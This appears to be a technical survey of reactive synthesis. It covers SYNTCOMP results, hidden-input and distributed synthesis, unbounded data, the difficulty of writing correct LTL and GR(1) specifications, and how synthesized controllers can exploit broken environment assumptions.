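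Bounded synthesis still has strengths. Of the 869 specifications that at least one tool solved in 2021, 108 were solved by no bounded-synthesis tool and 27 by no tool based on deterministic automata. Bounded synthesis also tended to produce smaller circuits, as expected of a method that looks for small solutions. In 2018 the bounded-synthesis tool BoWSer solved 27 fewer specifications than ltlsynt but earned 315 points for circuit size to ltlsynt's 258. Strix led in both specifications solved and circuit size from its first year, 2018. In 2021 ltlsynt solved 90% as many specifications as Strix but earned only 68% as many points.

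Machine learning has since entered the conventional tools. *SemML* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that ended Strix's years of dominance in the realizability contest. The tool labels each state of the automaton with the formulas that the rest of the run must satisfy. A small learned model uses these labels to predict which moves are likely to win, and the tool explores those first. A wrong prediction slows the search but cannot produce a wrong answer, because the game solver still has to find a winning strategy.

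In the 2025 synthesis contest, SemML solved 1,295 of the 1,586 specifications, two fewer than ltlsynt. Both tools had 60 minutes and 160 GB of memory per specification. Large reasoning models paired with a model checker have since solved more. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) describes a version that solves significantly more of the 2025 library than ltlsynt, Strix or the first SemML, and does so much faster. The new version has better learned guidance, and it replaces a textbook method for turning strategies into circuits with one that searches for small controllers. Its circuits are comparable in size to those of the other tools or smaller, and its state machines are significantly smaller.

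### What a shared library rewards

Before SYNTCOMP, developers had no common format for LTL specifications and no independent comparison of their tools. The competition provided both and also shaped the tools. According to the documentation of Spot, the software library that contains ltlsynt, its developers made ltlsynt with SYNTCOMP in mind.

The specifications are less varied than their number suggests. The 2025 library includes ten specifications of a circuit that detects when all clients have finished, for different numbers of clients. *Natural Synthesis* derives 57 parameterized specifications from such groups. A tool that handles one of these families better can gain many places at once. The specifications come from participants' research, the literature and automatic generation, so they are not a sample of what engineers in industry need. Most are also small. In 2021 the median specification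 had four inputs and three outputs, although the largest had 70 and 64.

The scoring also gives tools no credit for producing a counter-strategy, which would help an engineer find the mistake in an unrealizable specification. A tool only has to report that the specification is unrealizable. Křetínský and colleagues observe that many tools therefore concentrate on circuits for realizable specifications. They added counter-strategies to SemML 2.0, partly because newer methods for systems with unbounded data call an LTL synthesis tool repeatedly and learn from its counterexamples.

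A more basic limit is that SYNTCOMP judges every controller against the formula it supplies. The arbiter that ignores all requests and alternates its grants would pass the model checker, and because it needs only one bit of memory, it would score well for size. An engineer's objection to the unrequested grants would not affect the score, because the competition treats the formula as the complete statement of what the engineer wants. The one-hour time limit covers only the tool's work. Bloem and colleagues found that writing a complete specification of the AMBA arbiter "was not trivial", and no SYNTCOMP ranking measures that effort.

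## What happens when the world is partly hidden, unbounded or shared with other controllers?

SYNTCOMP specifications describe the textbook setting, in which one controller sees every input and chooses every output, and each signal is either true or false. In real systems, a robot's sensors often miss part of the room, a factory often has several machines with separate controllers, and the level in a tank is a number. Hidden inputs don't increase the worst-case complexity of LTL synthesis. Adding a second controller or numeric signals with no bound can make the problem undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every specification, however long it runs.

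### Hidden inputs

Suppose the arbiter cannot see the clients' requests. It can still satisfy its three original formulas by granting the bus to each client in turn, because that strategy doesn't depend on the requests. But if the engineer also forbids unrequested grants, no controller can satisfy all the formulas. Any grant might be unrequested, and an arbiter that never grants the bus may leave a client waiting forever.

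To decide such cases, an algorithm has to solve the game using only what the controller knows. The standard construction, which Finkbeiner credits to Reif, replaces each position of the game with the set of positions that the play might have reached, given what the controller has seen. For example, the two-state automaton for G (r → F g) has the states "clear" and "owed". If r is hidden, the controller knows after a grant that the automaton is in "clear". After a step without a grant, the automaton could be in either state, so the set is {clear, owed}. The controller must win on every run that fits its observations, and here it can do so by granting regularly. A game with m positions has up to 2^m such sets, so 20 positions can produce about a million sets. As in determinization, the sets alone are not enough for infinite runs, and the algorithm also needs records like those in Safra's trees.

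Kupferman and Leshkowitz (2025) explain in *Synthesis with Guided Environments* that hidden inputs make synthesis exponentially harder when the specification is an automaton, while synthesis from LTL remains 2EXPTIME-complete. With LTL, a single determinization can handle both the hidden inputs and the automaton's own nondeterminism. The construction takes a nondeterministic automaton for runs that violate the specification and lets it guess the hidden inputs as well as its own moves. The automaton then accepts a sequence of visible signals if some hidden inputs would make the run violate the specification. Determinizing it adds the second exponential, which LTL synthesis requires anyway.

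Kupferman and Leshkowitz also propose a way to handle hidden inputs when somebody in the environment knows them and has a reason to cooperate. A system that directs patients in a clinic can tell them to go to the first floor for a vaccine and to the second for the pharmacy, without asking why they came. This makes some unrealizable specifications realizable, but only if the patients follow the instructions.

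### Two controllers that cannot see each other's inputs

In 1990 Pnueli and Rosner considered two controllers, each with its own input and output. Neither sees the other's signals, but the specification may relate all four signals. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such specification, whether it is realizable.

The proof turns any Turing machine into a specification. In Walukiewicz's version, each controller receives some number of "wait" signals and then "go" at every step from then on. The aim is to force a controller that has waited i steps to write out, cell by cell, the machine's tape after i steps of computation. The specification cannot list all these tapes, so it makes three simpler demands:

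- A controller that receives "go" immediately writes the machine's starting tape.
- If both controllers receive their first "go" at the same step, they write the same tape.
- If controller 2 receives its first "go" one step after controller 1, it writes the tape that the machine would produce from controller 1's tape in one step.

Suppose controller 1 has waited three steps. Controller 2 may have waited three steps or four, and controller 1 cannot tell which, so the tape it writes has to be right in both cases. The starting tape therefore fixes what controller 2 writes after one wait. Controller 1 has to write the same tape after one wait, which fixes what controller 2 writes after two, and so on through the whole computation. Suitable controllers exist exactly when the machine never halts, and Turing showed that no algorithm can decide whether a machine halts. These controllers may need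 unlimited memory, but *Parameterized Synthesis* (Jacobs and Bloem, 2014) describes a variant that requires the machine to halt, so that finite-state controllers exist exactly when it does.

A single controller that saw both inputs would never have to carry out a long computation. It could write any tape twice if both "go" signals came together after three waits, and some other tape and its successor if they came one step apart.

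The proof that synthesis for one controller takes doubly exponential time uses a formula that has to compare distant cells on a tape, which limits the tape's length. Two controllers write their tapes side by side, so the formula only has to compare nearby cells and the tapes can be any length.

The specification links two controllers that cannot communicate, which could be considered unreasonable. Walukiewicz discusses "local" specifications, in which each requirement mentions the signals of only one controller. The two-controller problem then splits into two ordinary synthesis problems. But the problem becomes undecidable again if a third controller reads the outputs of the first two, because a requirement on that controller alone can be used to compare the two tapes.

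### Which arrangements are decidable?

*Uniform Distributed Synthesis* (Finkbeiner and Schewe, 2005) showed that synthesis is decidable for an arrangement of controllers exactly when the arrangement has no information fork. A fork exists if two controllers receive information from the environment, directly or through others, and neither can fully deduce what the other received. An algorithm can check for forks in time of order n²v for n processes and v variables.

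A pipeline has no information fork. Only its first controller receives input from the environment, and each controller passes messages to the next, so the earlier ones can compute everything the later ones receive. Pnueli and Rosner's pair also becomes decidable if controller 2 gets a copy of controller 1's input. A ring of four controllers that pass messages in both directions is decidable, but a ring of five is not.

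Even when the problem is decidable, solving it can take prohibitively long. Walukiewicz shows that each controller added to a pipeline can add another exponential to the running time. For pipelines of arbitrary length, the problem is therefore non-elementary, as is translating Church's original logic into automata.

Letting controllers tell each other what they have seen doesn't always make synthesis decidable. Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries*, studied two controllers that send each other their complete histories in every round, over links that may lose one of the two messages but never both. They gave a computer-checked proof that synthesis is still undecidable in this setting. A sender doesn't learn immediately whether its latest message arrived, and this uncertainty accumulates. Each round has three possible outcomes,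 so there are 3^r possible delivery histories after r rounds, and the proof uses them to store numbers of unlimited size.

Bollig and colleagues also showed that, for any restriction on message loss that a finite automaton can describe, the two-controller problem is decidable exactly when the controllers can agree on a common value within a bounded time, and can do so repeatedly. An earlier result assumed that both controllers always learn which messages arrived. Under that assumption, limiting the number of consecutive rounds in which no message arrives is enough to make the problem decidable. For decidability, knowing what the other controller has received is therefore more important than being able to send long messages.

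Controllers that run at their own pace and exchange all their information whenever they synchronize are somewhat easier to synthesize. *Distributed synthesis for acyclic architectures* (2014) proves that synthesis is decidable for such controllers if the links between them form a tree. The running time is a tower of exponentials whose height is the depth of the tree, so it is only singly exponential for a server whose clients do not communicate with each other. According to Bollig and colleagues, later work showed that the general case is undecidable even when controllers exchange all their information.

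### One design for any number of clients

The tool that synthesized the AMBA arbiter had to start again for each number of masters. The goal of parameterized synthesis is a single design that works for every number. Jacobs and Bloem study rings of identical controllers, one per client, that pass a token around. They use a model-checking theorem of Emerson and Namjoshi, which implies that, for requirements like the arbiter's, a design that passes the token fairly and works in rings of up to four controllers works in rings of every size.

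The theorem reduces infinitely many problems to one small distributed problem, but that problem is also undecidable. Two controllers in a ring can use the token to synchronize, so Pnueli and Rosner's construction applies with small changes.

An undecidable problem can still have easy instances. Jacobs and Bloem used bounded synthesis with an SMT solver. This method eventually finds a design if one exists, but may run forever if none does. For the arbiter, it took about 5.5 seconds with four controllers in the ring, but about 100 seconds with five. Each controller has two states, grants the bus to its client whenever it holds the token, and then passes the token on. Like the simplest two-client arbiter, it ignores the requests.

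### Unbounded data

A controller that works with integers, such as stock levels or positions on an unlimited track, plays a game with infinitely many states. Two integers are enough to make synthesis undecidable, because a program that can add 1 to either of them, subtract 1 and test for zero can simulate any Turing machine. A specification can permit only the steps of such a program and require that the program never halt. The controller then has no real choices, so the specification is realizable exactly when the program runs forever.

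*Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (Maderbacher and Bloem, 2025) adds a parameter that limits how many steps the program runs. An algorithm can decide whether the specification is realizable for any one value of the parameter, but no algorithm can decide whether it is realizable for all values.

Tools solve many such problems anyway, by one of two main methods. The first keeps the three nested loops of GR(1) synthesis but stores sets of positions as arithmetic formulas, such as 0 ≤ x ≤ 6, instead of BDDs. An SMT solver computes the positions from which the controller can force the play into a given set. *Synthesis from Infinite-State Generalized Reactivity(1) Specifications* (Maderbacher, Windisch and Bloem) gives an example in which a real number x must stay between 0 and 6 and come close to each end infinitely often. At each step the controller adds 1, subtracts 1 or does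 neither, and the environment adds a disturbance between −1 and 1. The specification assumes that the disturbance is positive infinitely often and negative infinitely often. The synthesized program is short. When moving x down, for example, it subtracts 1 unless that would take x below 0. Eliminating the quantifiers in "for every input there is an output" takes the most computation, and the loops may never finish.

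The second method, predicate abstraction, replaces each number with finitely many true-or-false statements about it, such as x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 4. This gives a finite game that an ordinary LTL synthesis tool can solve. If x lies between 1 and 4 and the controller subtracts 1, the statements do not determine whether x is now 0, so the environment chooses. This only gives the environment extra options, so a controller that wins the finite game also wins the original one. A counter-strategy, however, may depend on a choice that the actual numbers do not allow. If so, the tool adds statements to exclude that choice and tries again.

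Adding statements is sometimes not enough. If x starts at an unknown value and the controller keeps subtracting 1, x must eventually reach 0, but no finite list of thresholds proves this for every starting value. *sweap* (Azzopardi, Di Stefano and Piterman, 2026) describes a tool that handles such cases by adding a liveness assumption, namely that a quantity that decreases infinitely often but increases only finitely often eventually falls below the next threshold.

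Azzopardi and colleagues compared sweap with Issy, a tool that analyses the infinite game more directly, on 266 integer problems from the literature, giving each tool ten minutes per problem. Of the 200 realizable problems, sweap synthesized a controller for 165 and Issy for 126. The sweap figure counts a problem as solved if either of two configurations succeeded. Both tools scale poorly with the number of dimensions. On one obstacle problem, sweap needed about 5 seconds in one dimension and 11 in two, but neither tool solved the six-dimensional version.

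Maderbacher and Bloem's tool, Prasanva, solves a few small instances of a parameterized problem and generalizes from them. In one problem, a robot moves back and forth between the ends of a track, min and max, while wind pushes it. Prasanva first solved the tracks from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3, and from these it derived a rule for moving left that depended on max − 1. On both tracks max − 1 equals min + 1, so the two examples could not show that the rule should depend on min. When Prasanva tried to prove the rule correct for every track, the proof failed for the track from −4 to 0. It then added that track as a third example and found the right rule.

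Prasanva solved all but two of Maderbacher and Bloem's benchmarks within the five-minute limit, but it too slows down sharply as the number of dimensions grows. A task in which a robot collects tokens took 4.5 seconds in two dimensions and 142 seconds in three. In four dimensions, the tool ran out of time before solving its first small instance.

### Continuous dynamics

The position and speed of a physical object change continuously, so applying finite synthesis usually involves dividing the range of each variable into intervals, which cuts the state space into a grid of cells. For each cell and each control action, a program computes all the cells the system could reach in one time step. In the resulting game, the controller picks the action and the environment picks one of those cells. If the physical model is right and the program hasn't missed any reachable cells, a controller that wins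 this game also works on the continuous system.

The grid can make a solvable problem look unsolvable. Suppose an object moves 0.4 metres per step and the cells are one metre wide. From the cell between 2 and 3 metres, the object's next position lies between 2.4 and 3.4, so it is either in the same cell or in the next one. The environment can choose the same cell every time, and in the finite game the object never gets out, while the real object leaves after at most three steps. Cells narrower than 0.4 metres would remove this error, but a finer grid has many more cells:

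| Dimensions | Example | 10 intervals per dimension | 20 intervals per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Position and speed on a track | 100 | 400 |
| 6 | Position and velocity of a drone | 10^6 | 6.4 × 10^7 |
| 12 | Position and velocity of two drones | 10^12 | 4.1 × 10^15 |

A program that processes a million cells per second needs one second to go through the coarse grid for one drone and almost twelve days for two. Synthesis has to do this many times. The grid is also very coarse, since dividing 100 metres into ten intervals makes each one 10 metres wide. Storing sets of states as formulas avoids the grid, but the results for sweap and Prasanva suggest that extra dimensions still require much more computation.

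### Splitting the problem

The standard response is to synthesize a controller for each part of the system separately. For two drones with six dimensions each, this requires two grids of a million cells instead of one joint grid of 10^12 cells. Because the drones can affect each other, each controller needs assumptions about the other drone, and the other drone's controller must guarantee that they hold. This is called assume-guarantee, or compositional, synthesis. The engineer has to find assumptions that are strong enough for each controller to do its job but weak enough for the other controller to guarantee.

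The two proofs now depend on each other, which is sometimes harmless. Suppose each drone has its own range of altitudes, and each controller guarantees that its drone will be in its range at the next step if the other drone has stayed in its range up to now. If both drones start in their ranges, both guarantees apply, so both drones are still in their ranges at the next step. The guarantees then apply again, and by induction both drones stay in their ranges forever.

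The same reasoning fails for liveness. Suppose each controller guarantees that its drone will eventually land if the other drone eventually lands. If both drones stay in the air forever, both controllers have kept their guarantees, because both assumptions are false. The induction doesn't work because there is no first step at which a guarantee to land eventually is broken.

An engineer can break the circle by requiring drone 1 to land without assuming anything about drone 2's landing, and letting drone 2 assume that drone 1 will land. But fixing the order in advance excludes some solutions that a joint controller could use, such as letting the drone with less charge land first.

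## Why is it hard to write a specification that means what was intended?

A synthesized controller satisfies its specification, so any mistake in the specification ends up in the controller. Engineers who verify finished systems also write wrong formulas, but they have two advantages. They can write and check properties one at a time, while synthesis has to consider all of them together (Ma'ayan and Maoz, *Using Reactive Synthesis*, 2023). They also have a system to compare with the specification (Ehlers and Raman, *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, 2014). When a run of the system violates the specification, they inspect the run and decide which of the two is wrong, and over time this corrects both. Synthesis starts without a system, so there is nothing to compare the specification with.

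### What a missing formula does

Suppose an engineer who specifies the two-client arbiter forgets the formula G ¬(g1 ∧ g2), which forbids simultaneous grants. If she is verifying an arbiter that a colleague built by hand, she loses one check, but the arbiter probably still never grants both clients the bus at once, because the colleague knew they cannot share it. If she is synthesizing the arbiter, the tool may return a controller that grants the bus to both clients at every step. That controller satisfies the two remaining formulas and needs no memory, so a tool that searches for small controllers is especially likely to find it. If she forgets G (r2 → F g2) instead, the tool may return a controller that serves only client 1.

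In *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019) distinguish this kind of mistake, demanding too little, from demanding too much. If an engineer demands too much, the tool reports that no controller exists, but if the engineer demands too little, it produces a controller without indicating which of its choices the formulas required. Even the arbiter's full set of three formulas leaves choices open, such as which client goes first when both ask at once. Kress-Gazit and Torfah conclude that nobody can formally define when a specification is complete, because that depends on what the designer wants.

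Adding the missing requirement can go wrong too. To discourage grants that nobody requested, Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest changing the promise to client 1 into

G (r1 ↔ F g1)

This formula is much stronger than "client 1 gets a grant exactly when it asks", though the two look alike. At any step where client 1 is silent, the formula forbids every later grant to client 1. If client 1 is silent at the first step and asks at the second, the formula both forbids and requires a later grant, so no controller can satisfy it. A working version keeps the original promise and adds G (g1 → (r1 ∨ h1)), where h1 is the extra output from the GR(1) encoding that is true while client 1 is waiting for a grant.

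### Twenty students and 88 specifications

Ma'ayan and Maoz followed 20 students at Tel Aviv University through a 13-week workshop on reactive synthesis. The students were senior computer science undergraduates with no background in formal methods, and more than half worked part-time as software engineers. They used Spectra, a language and tool set for GR(1) specifications from the researchers' own group. The course taught them what Spectra's constructs mean but deliberately left out how the synthesizer works.

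After a four-week introduction, the students worked in teams of two on four tasks: a robot that avoids obstacles on its way to a target, a patrolling robot, a vacuum cleaner that manages its battery, and the traffic lights of a junction with pedestrians and emergency vehicles. They wrote 88 specifications and saved 599 versions of them. Ma’ayan and Maoz also collected 2,809 chat messages. The junction specifications had a median length of about 200 lines, with 17 assumptions and 30 guarantees.

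Twelve percent of the specifications the teams saved were unrealizable. The problem probably occurred more often, because several teams checked realizability after each small addition and repaired the specification when the check failed. Unrealizability came up 242 times in the messages and version notes, which the researchers estimated was about a tenth of all discussion. Even small changes could make a specification unrealizable. One team did this by adding a guarantee that a counter would stay the same unless the robot was cleaning or the counter was at zero, and the team never managed to repair the specification.

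Another team needed several attempts to get one requirement of the junction right, namely that waiting cars eventually drive. The specification was unrealizable because fog might never lift, so the team assumed that infinitely often there is no fog:

G F ¬fog

It was still unrealizable, because road works might never end. The team added

G F ¬roadworks

and the check failed a third time. The environment could now alternate between fog at one step and road works at the next. Both assumptions hold on such a run, yet at no step is the road free of both. The cars need a stronger assumption, G F (¬fog ∧ ¬roadworks).

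The team made these assumptions about weather and road works because the tool could not find a controller without them. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) warn in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* that engineers may choose assumptions that make a specification realizable, whether or not those assumptions describe the real environment.

Spectra can show which guarantees conflict and how the environment defeats every controller. This information immediately showed the junction team where each problem was, but it was much less useful for larger specifications. One team got a list of 14 conflicting guarantees scattered across the specification, and each check took at least half an hour. The team went back to disabling paragraphs by hand and restoring them in different orders. Another team got a counter-strategy with more than 200 states and decided to change the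 specification without trying to understand the counter-strategy.

Most importantly, all participants reported bugs in specifications they had considered correct, even though these were realizable and did not let the controller win by forcing the environment to break its assumptions. One team had written assumptions where it needed guarantees, and the specification still passed both of Spectra's checks. Although their controllers were correct by construction, the students relied on testing, and mostly found such bugs by running the controller in a simulated environment with random behaviour. Some faults appeared only once in many runs, and one team had already built further features on a faulty specification before it noticed the error.

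It is uncertain how far this generalizes. The students came from one university and used one tool, and the course left out two newer debugging aids that the researchers did not consider ready for ordinary users. No comparison group programmed the same controllers by hand, so the study can't show that people make more mistakes in specifications than in programs. Some teams thought the opposite, because writing a specification had forced them to think about correctness from the start. People with more training would presumably have had fewer unrealizable specifications, but they would still face the more serious problem, because no check compares a formula with what its author wanted. Two specialists had this problem when they wrote the faulty double arrow in G (r1 ↔ F g1) for an arbiter with two clients.

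### When the specification is longer than the program

*Developing a Practical Reactive Synthesis Tool* (Ryzhyk and Walker, 2016) reports on several years of work with Termite, a tool that synthesizes device drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls hardware. The user describes the device and the operating system in a C-like language and states the goals. Termite turns this description into a GR(1) game and solves it.

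One example is a mechanical jukebox. A rotating drum holds up to 256 records, and an arm moves the selected record to the turntable and back. The specification has to describe the states of the machine, the effect of each command, when each command is safe, and when the user may select a record. The goal is that, infinitely often, no selection is waiting. The specification takes about 80 lines, while the controller takes fewer than 40.

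The difference is larger for real hardware. For eight drivers, including those for a webcam, a disk controller and a clock, the specifications total 3,164 lines and the synthesized code totals 545. Ryzhyk and Walker are not surprised by this, because engineers usually design machines to be simple to control. In checkers, by contrast, the rules are short and a winning strategy is complicated. Synthesizing a driver therefore saves work only if most of the specification already exists. Ryzhyk and Walker's first lesson is to reuse specifications. One model of the operating system can serve a whole class of drivers, such as all network drivers, and hardware developers already write a model of each device when they design it.

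Their second lesson is that synthesis requires much the same knowledge as writing the driver by hand. They illustrate this by deleting one line from the jukebox specification, so that the machine ignores the command to put a record on the turntable. Termite reports that no controller exists and opens a debugger, in which the user plays the controller against the environment's counter-strategy. When the debugger simulates a customer's request for a record, the user types the command to put the record on the turntable and waits for a signal that never comes. The user then finds the missing line by stepping through the model. The method works because the user already knows what a correct controller would do.

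In the worst case, the user writes the whole controller in the debugger before finding the mistake. Ryzhyk and Walker's third lesson is therefore to work in small steps. The user first synthesizes a fragment, such as the device's initialization alone, and then enables further functions one by one. If the specification becomes unrealizable, the mistake is probably in the latest addition. Several of the Tel Aviv teams arrived at the same method on their own.

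The fourth lesson is that a controller can satisfy the specification and still be unsatisfactory. Early versions of Termite generated all the code automatically, and Ryzhyk and Walker found after several years that this "consistently failed to produce satisfactory implementations". The first jukebox controller left the last record on the turntable when it had finished playing. This met the goal, since no selection was waiting, but the next customer had to wait longer while the arm put the old record away. In principle one can rule this out by adding a requirement to the specification, but Ryzhyk and Walker usually found it easier to change the code.

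Termite now lets the user write or edit parts of the controller, checks that a correct controller can still include them, and generates the rest. In the eight drivers, it generated between 60% and 90% of the code without help. Some of the manual changes improved slow or badly structured code. Others were necessary because the generated code read internal device variables that a real driver cannot see. Termite could generate such code because it solves a game in which the controller sees everything, a simplification its developers chose to reduce computation.

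The tool's developers were describing their own experience with fairly simple devices, and they did not measure how much time synthesis saved. Their account is useful alongside the classroom study because they were experts with good debugging tools, and they still stopped trying to put everything they wanted into the specification.

### What the debugging aids can find

An unrealizable core is a set of guarantees that no controller can satisfy together, but that becomes realizable if one removes any single guarantee. A tool can find one by removing guarantees and checking realizability again each time. Maoz and Shalom (2021), in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, give the example of a lift that serves three floors. Among other things, the specification requires that:

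- the lift starts on floor 1;
- it never moves up unless somebody has pressed a button;
- it visits each floor infinitely often.

If nobody ever presses a button, the lift can't leave floor 1. The first two requirements and "visit floor 2 infinitely often" therefore form a core. An engineer who sees only this core might drop the visits to floor 2, but the specification would remain unrealizable because it has five other cores. All six contain the rule against moving up without a request, so that rule is the only guarantee she could weaken or remove on its own to repair the specification. But she may prefer to keep the rule and give up the regular visits, so that the lift moves up only when called.

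Maoz and Shalom computed cores for 40 unrealizable specifications from earlier student projects. A core typically contained about 5 of some 25 guarantees, which narrows the search. However, 28 of the specifications had more than one core, and five had at least 50. Maoz and Shalom developed faster algorithms for finding one core or all of them, but did not test whether engineers find cores helpful. The later classroom study suggests that engineers do, as long as the core is small and appears quickly.

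A counter-strategy gives different information, namely what the environment does to win. Kress-Gazit and Torfah add an input a to the arbiter, which is true when the bus is available, and the requirement that the arbiter never grant the bus when it is unavailable:

G (¬a → (¬g1 ∧ ¬g2))

The specification is now unrealizable. In the counter-strategy, client 1 makes a request at the first step and a stays false forever. Kress-Gazit and Torfah remark that an environment that never makes the bus available is not necessarily realistic, so one of their repairs is to assume G F a. The other is a weaker promise to each client. For client 1 it is

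G (r1 → ((¬a ∨ g2) W g1))

where W is a version of "until" that also allows the wait to last forever. The idea is that client 1 waits only while the bus is unavailable or client 2 has it. With the weaker promises the specification is realizable, but one controller that satisfies it grants client 2 the bus whenever the bus is available and never grants it to client 1. The counter-strategy helped to find the conflict, and the weaker promises removed it by permitting starvation. A realizability check cannot detect this.

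Vacuity checks look for parts of a formula that don't affect whether it holds. For instance, the promise G (r1 → F g1) holds vacuously if it still holds when r1 is replaced with "true". *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) cites an estimate by Beer and colleagues that about 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

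The arbiter that alternates its grants and ignores all requests fails this test, because it satisfies G F g1 whether or not client 1 ever requests the bus. Some synthesis algorithms therefore search for controllers that satisfy a specification non-vacuously. But the other two-state arbiter, which keeps granting the bus to one client until the other requests it, passes the test even though it grants client 1 the bus at the first step, before either client has requested it. It passes because client 1 eventually stops receiving grants if client 2 requests the bus once and client 1 never does, so client 1's requests matter.

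A coverage check changes one output in one state of the controller and tests whether the specification still holds. If it does, the specification does not determine that output. Both two-state arbiters pass this check completely, because any single change either removes a grant that some client needs or grants the bus to both clients at once. Neither check catches the second arbiter's unrequested grants, because the specification has no requirement about them.

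Ehlers and Raman use reports that the engineer can compare with her expectations. In one example, a robot must travel to a target region after receiving a signal to move, and the environment may send that signal only after the robot has reported that it is ready. The engineer expects the robot to tolerate one movement error, but the analysis shows that it can tolerate five. The specification never requires the robot to report that it is ready, so the robot can avoid the whole task. A second analysis also hints at this problem by showing that the specification stays realizable even if the "ready" output is permanently false. Once the missing guarantee is added, the robot tolerates one error, as expected.

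This is the most promising aid for finding omissions because it brings in information from outside the formulas. It therefore depends on the engineer knowing roughly how many errors the robot should tolerate, and if she misunderstood the robot's task, her expectations would be wrong too. Ehlers and Raman acknowledge that their techniques cannot detect an engineer's misunderstanding of what the system is for.

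### Learning a specification from example runs

People can often recognize bad behaviour even if they can't write a formula that excludes it. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) presents GR1MINE, a tool that learns specifications from examples. It takes a set of good runs and a set of bad ones and searches for a GR(1) specification that separates them. Every good run that satisfies the learned assumptions must also satisfy the learned guarantees, and every bad run must satisfy the assumptions but violate at least one guarantee. A SAT solver tries simple specifications first and returns the first one that fits.

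Kouteili and colleagues tested GR1MINE on 120 known specifications. For each one, they generated 20 good and 20 bad runs, each with six steps, some of which repeat forever. GR1MINE found a separating specification in 98 cases within three minutes, and all 98 were realizable. A general LTL learner found 51, of which 12 were unrealizable. One of these required a sender to eventually make a request, which a controller cannot bring about. GR1MINE avoids this mistake because it distinguishes inputs from outputs and can use a sender's request only as an assumption.

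The experiment shows that learning is fast and that the learned specifications are suitable for synthesis. Kouteili and colleagues did not measure how well the learned and original specifications agree on other runs, so the experiment does not show that they mean the same thing. Specifications with different meanings can fit the same forty short runs. Suppose that the good runs come from the alternating arbiter and that client 2 waits forever in every bad run. A specification whose only guarantee is G F g2 separates the good runs from the bad ones, but an arbiter that only ever serves client 2 also satisfies it. Excluding that arbiter requires a bad run in which client 1 waits. An engineer who forgets to write a formula about client 1 may also forget to supply that run.

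Georgescu and colleagues start from an existing specification and a run that contradicts it. In their example, an arbiter's specification assumes that the bus is always available (G a), but the bus becomes unavailable during operation. Their method weakens the assumption until it allows the observed run. If the specification is then unrealizable, the method uses counter-strategies to weaken the guarantees as well. An earlier method they discuss deleted the assumption, along with the guarantee that the arbiter never grants an unavailable bus. Replacing G a with G F a, which assumes only that the bus is available infinitely often, avoids both deletions because the arbiter can wait until the bus is available again.

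There are usually many such repairs, so Georgescu and colleagues define a preference for those that preserve the strongest guarantees. In all five of their case studies, they found a repair that kept every original guarantee. But a run in which the bus is unavailable for one step doesn't show that it will ever be available again. Preferring strong guarantees favours the assumption that it will, so that assumption may again be learned more because it makes the specification realizable than because evidence about the bus supports it.

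They mention another repair that keeps all the guarantees, which is to assume G ((g1 ∨ g2) → a), meaning that the bus is available whenever the arbiter grants it. This is logically equivalent to the guarantee that the arbiter never grants an unavailable bus, so the specification would assume what the arbiter is supposed to ensure. If "assumptions imply guarantees" is read as ordinary logical implication, the arbiter could satisfy the whole specification by granting the bus while it is unavailable, because that would make the assumption false.

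## What happens when the environment breaks the assumptions, or the controller makes it break them?

The formula "assumptions imply guarantees" is true whenever an assumption is false, whatever the controller does. A controller can therefore satisfy it either by meeting the guarantees or by making the environment break an assumption, and standard synthesis treats both as equally good.

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this with a coach who promises the owners of a team to win a match as long as no player suffers an injury. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player in the last few minutes. Their formal example has one request signal r and one grant signal g:

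(G F r ∧ G (r → X (¬r W g))) → G (r → X g)

The left side assumes that the environment makes infinitely many requests, and that after each request it makes no other until it gets a grant. The guarantee is a grant one step after every request. Now take a controller that never grants anything. The environment has only three options:

- It never makes a request, which breaks the first assumption.
- It makes one request and waits for a grant forever, which also breaks the first assumption.
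- It makes a second request, which breaks the second assumption because no grant came in between.

At least one assumption is false on every run, so the implication is true and the controller counts as correct, although it never issues a required grant. A useful controller could grant at every step, which would meet the guarantee whether or not the assumptions held. Neither controller needs memory, so even a tool that looks for the smallest controller could return either one.

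Bloem and colleagues propose four aims for a synthesized controller:

- Be correct: meet the guarantees if the environment meets the assumptions.
- Don't be lazy: meet the guarantees as well as possible even when an assumption fails.
- Never give up: if no strategy can enforce the guarantees against every environment, still try to meet them where the environment allows it.
- Cooperate: where possible, let the environment meet its assumptions, or help it to.

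Standard synthesis achieves only the first. Suppose an air traffic system assumes that fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. If 100 or more arrive, a lazy controller may stop serving all of them, although it could have served most normally and delayed the rest. The system might be able to handle far more than 100 planes unless they all signal an emergency at once, but an algorithm that considers only the worst case would treat the position as lost and choose arbitrary outputs.

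Bloem and colleagues reviewed eleven approaches, including standard synthesis, and found that none achieved all four aims. They suspect that no perfect solution exists, because the right behaviour depends on the application.

### The stricter reading in GR(1)

GR(1) synthesis does not use the plain implication. In the version that Georgescu and colleagues write out, the controller has three duties:

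- If the environment's initial conditions hold, the controller's must hold too.
- At every step, if the environment has followed its step-by-step rules so far, the controller must follow its own.
- If the environment follows its rules forever and everything it should do infinitely often does happen infinitely often, the controller must reach each of its goals infinitely often.

Under this reading, the controller that never grants loses. Once the environment makes a request and the controller fails to grant it at the next step, the controller has broken a rule before the environment has broken any.

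The stricter reading also matters for the extra outputs that engineers use for bookkeeping in GR(1), such as the signal that records whether a client is owed a grant. In an example from Ehlers and Raman, the controller must keep a flag showing whether an input has been on an odd number of times. The environment may send a certain signal only while the flag is up, and must send it at least once every two steps. Under the plain implication, the controller can win by wrongly keeping the flag down for two steps in a row, which leaves the environment no legal move. The stricter reading rules out this strategy. Ehlers and Raman recommend checking realizability under both readings, because an unexpected difference, or an unexpected lack of one, often indicates a mistake.

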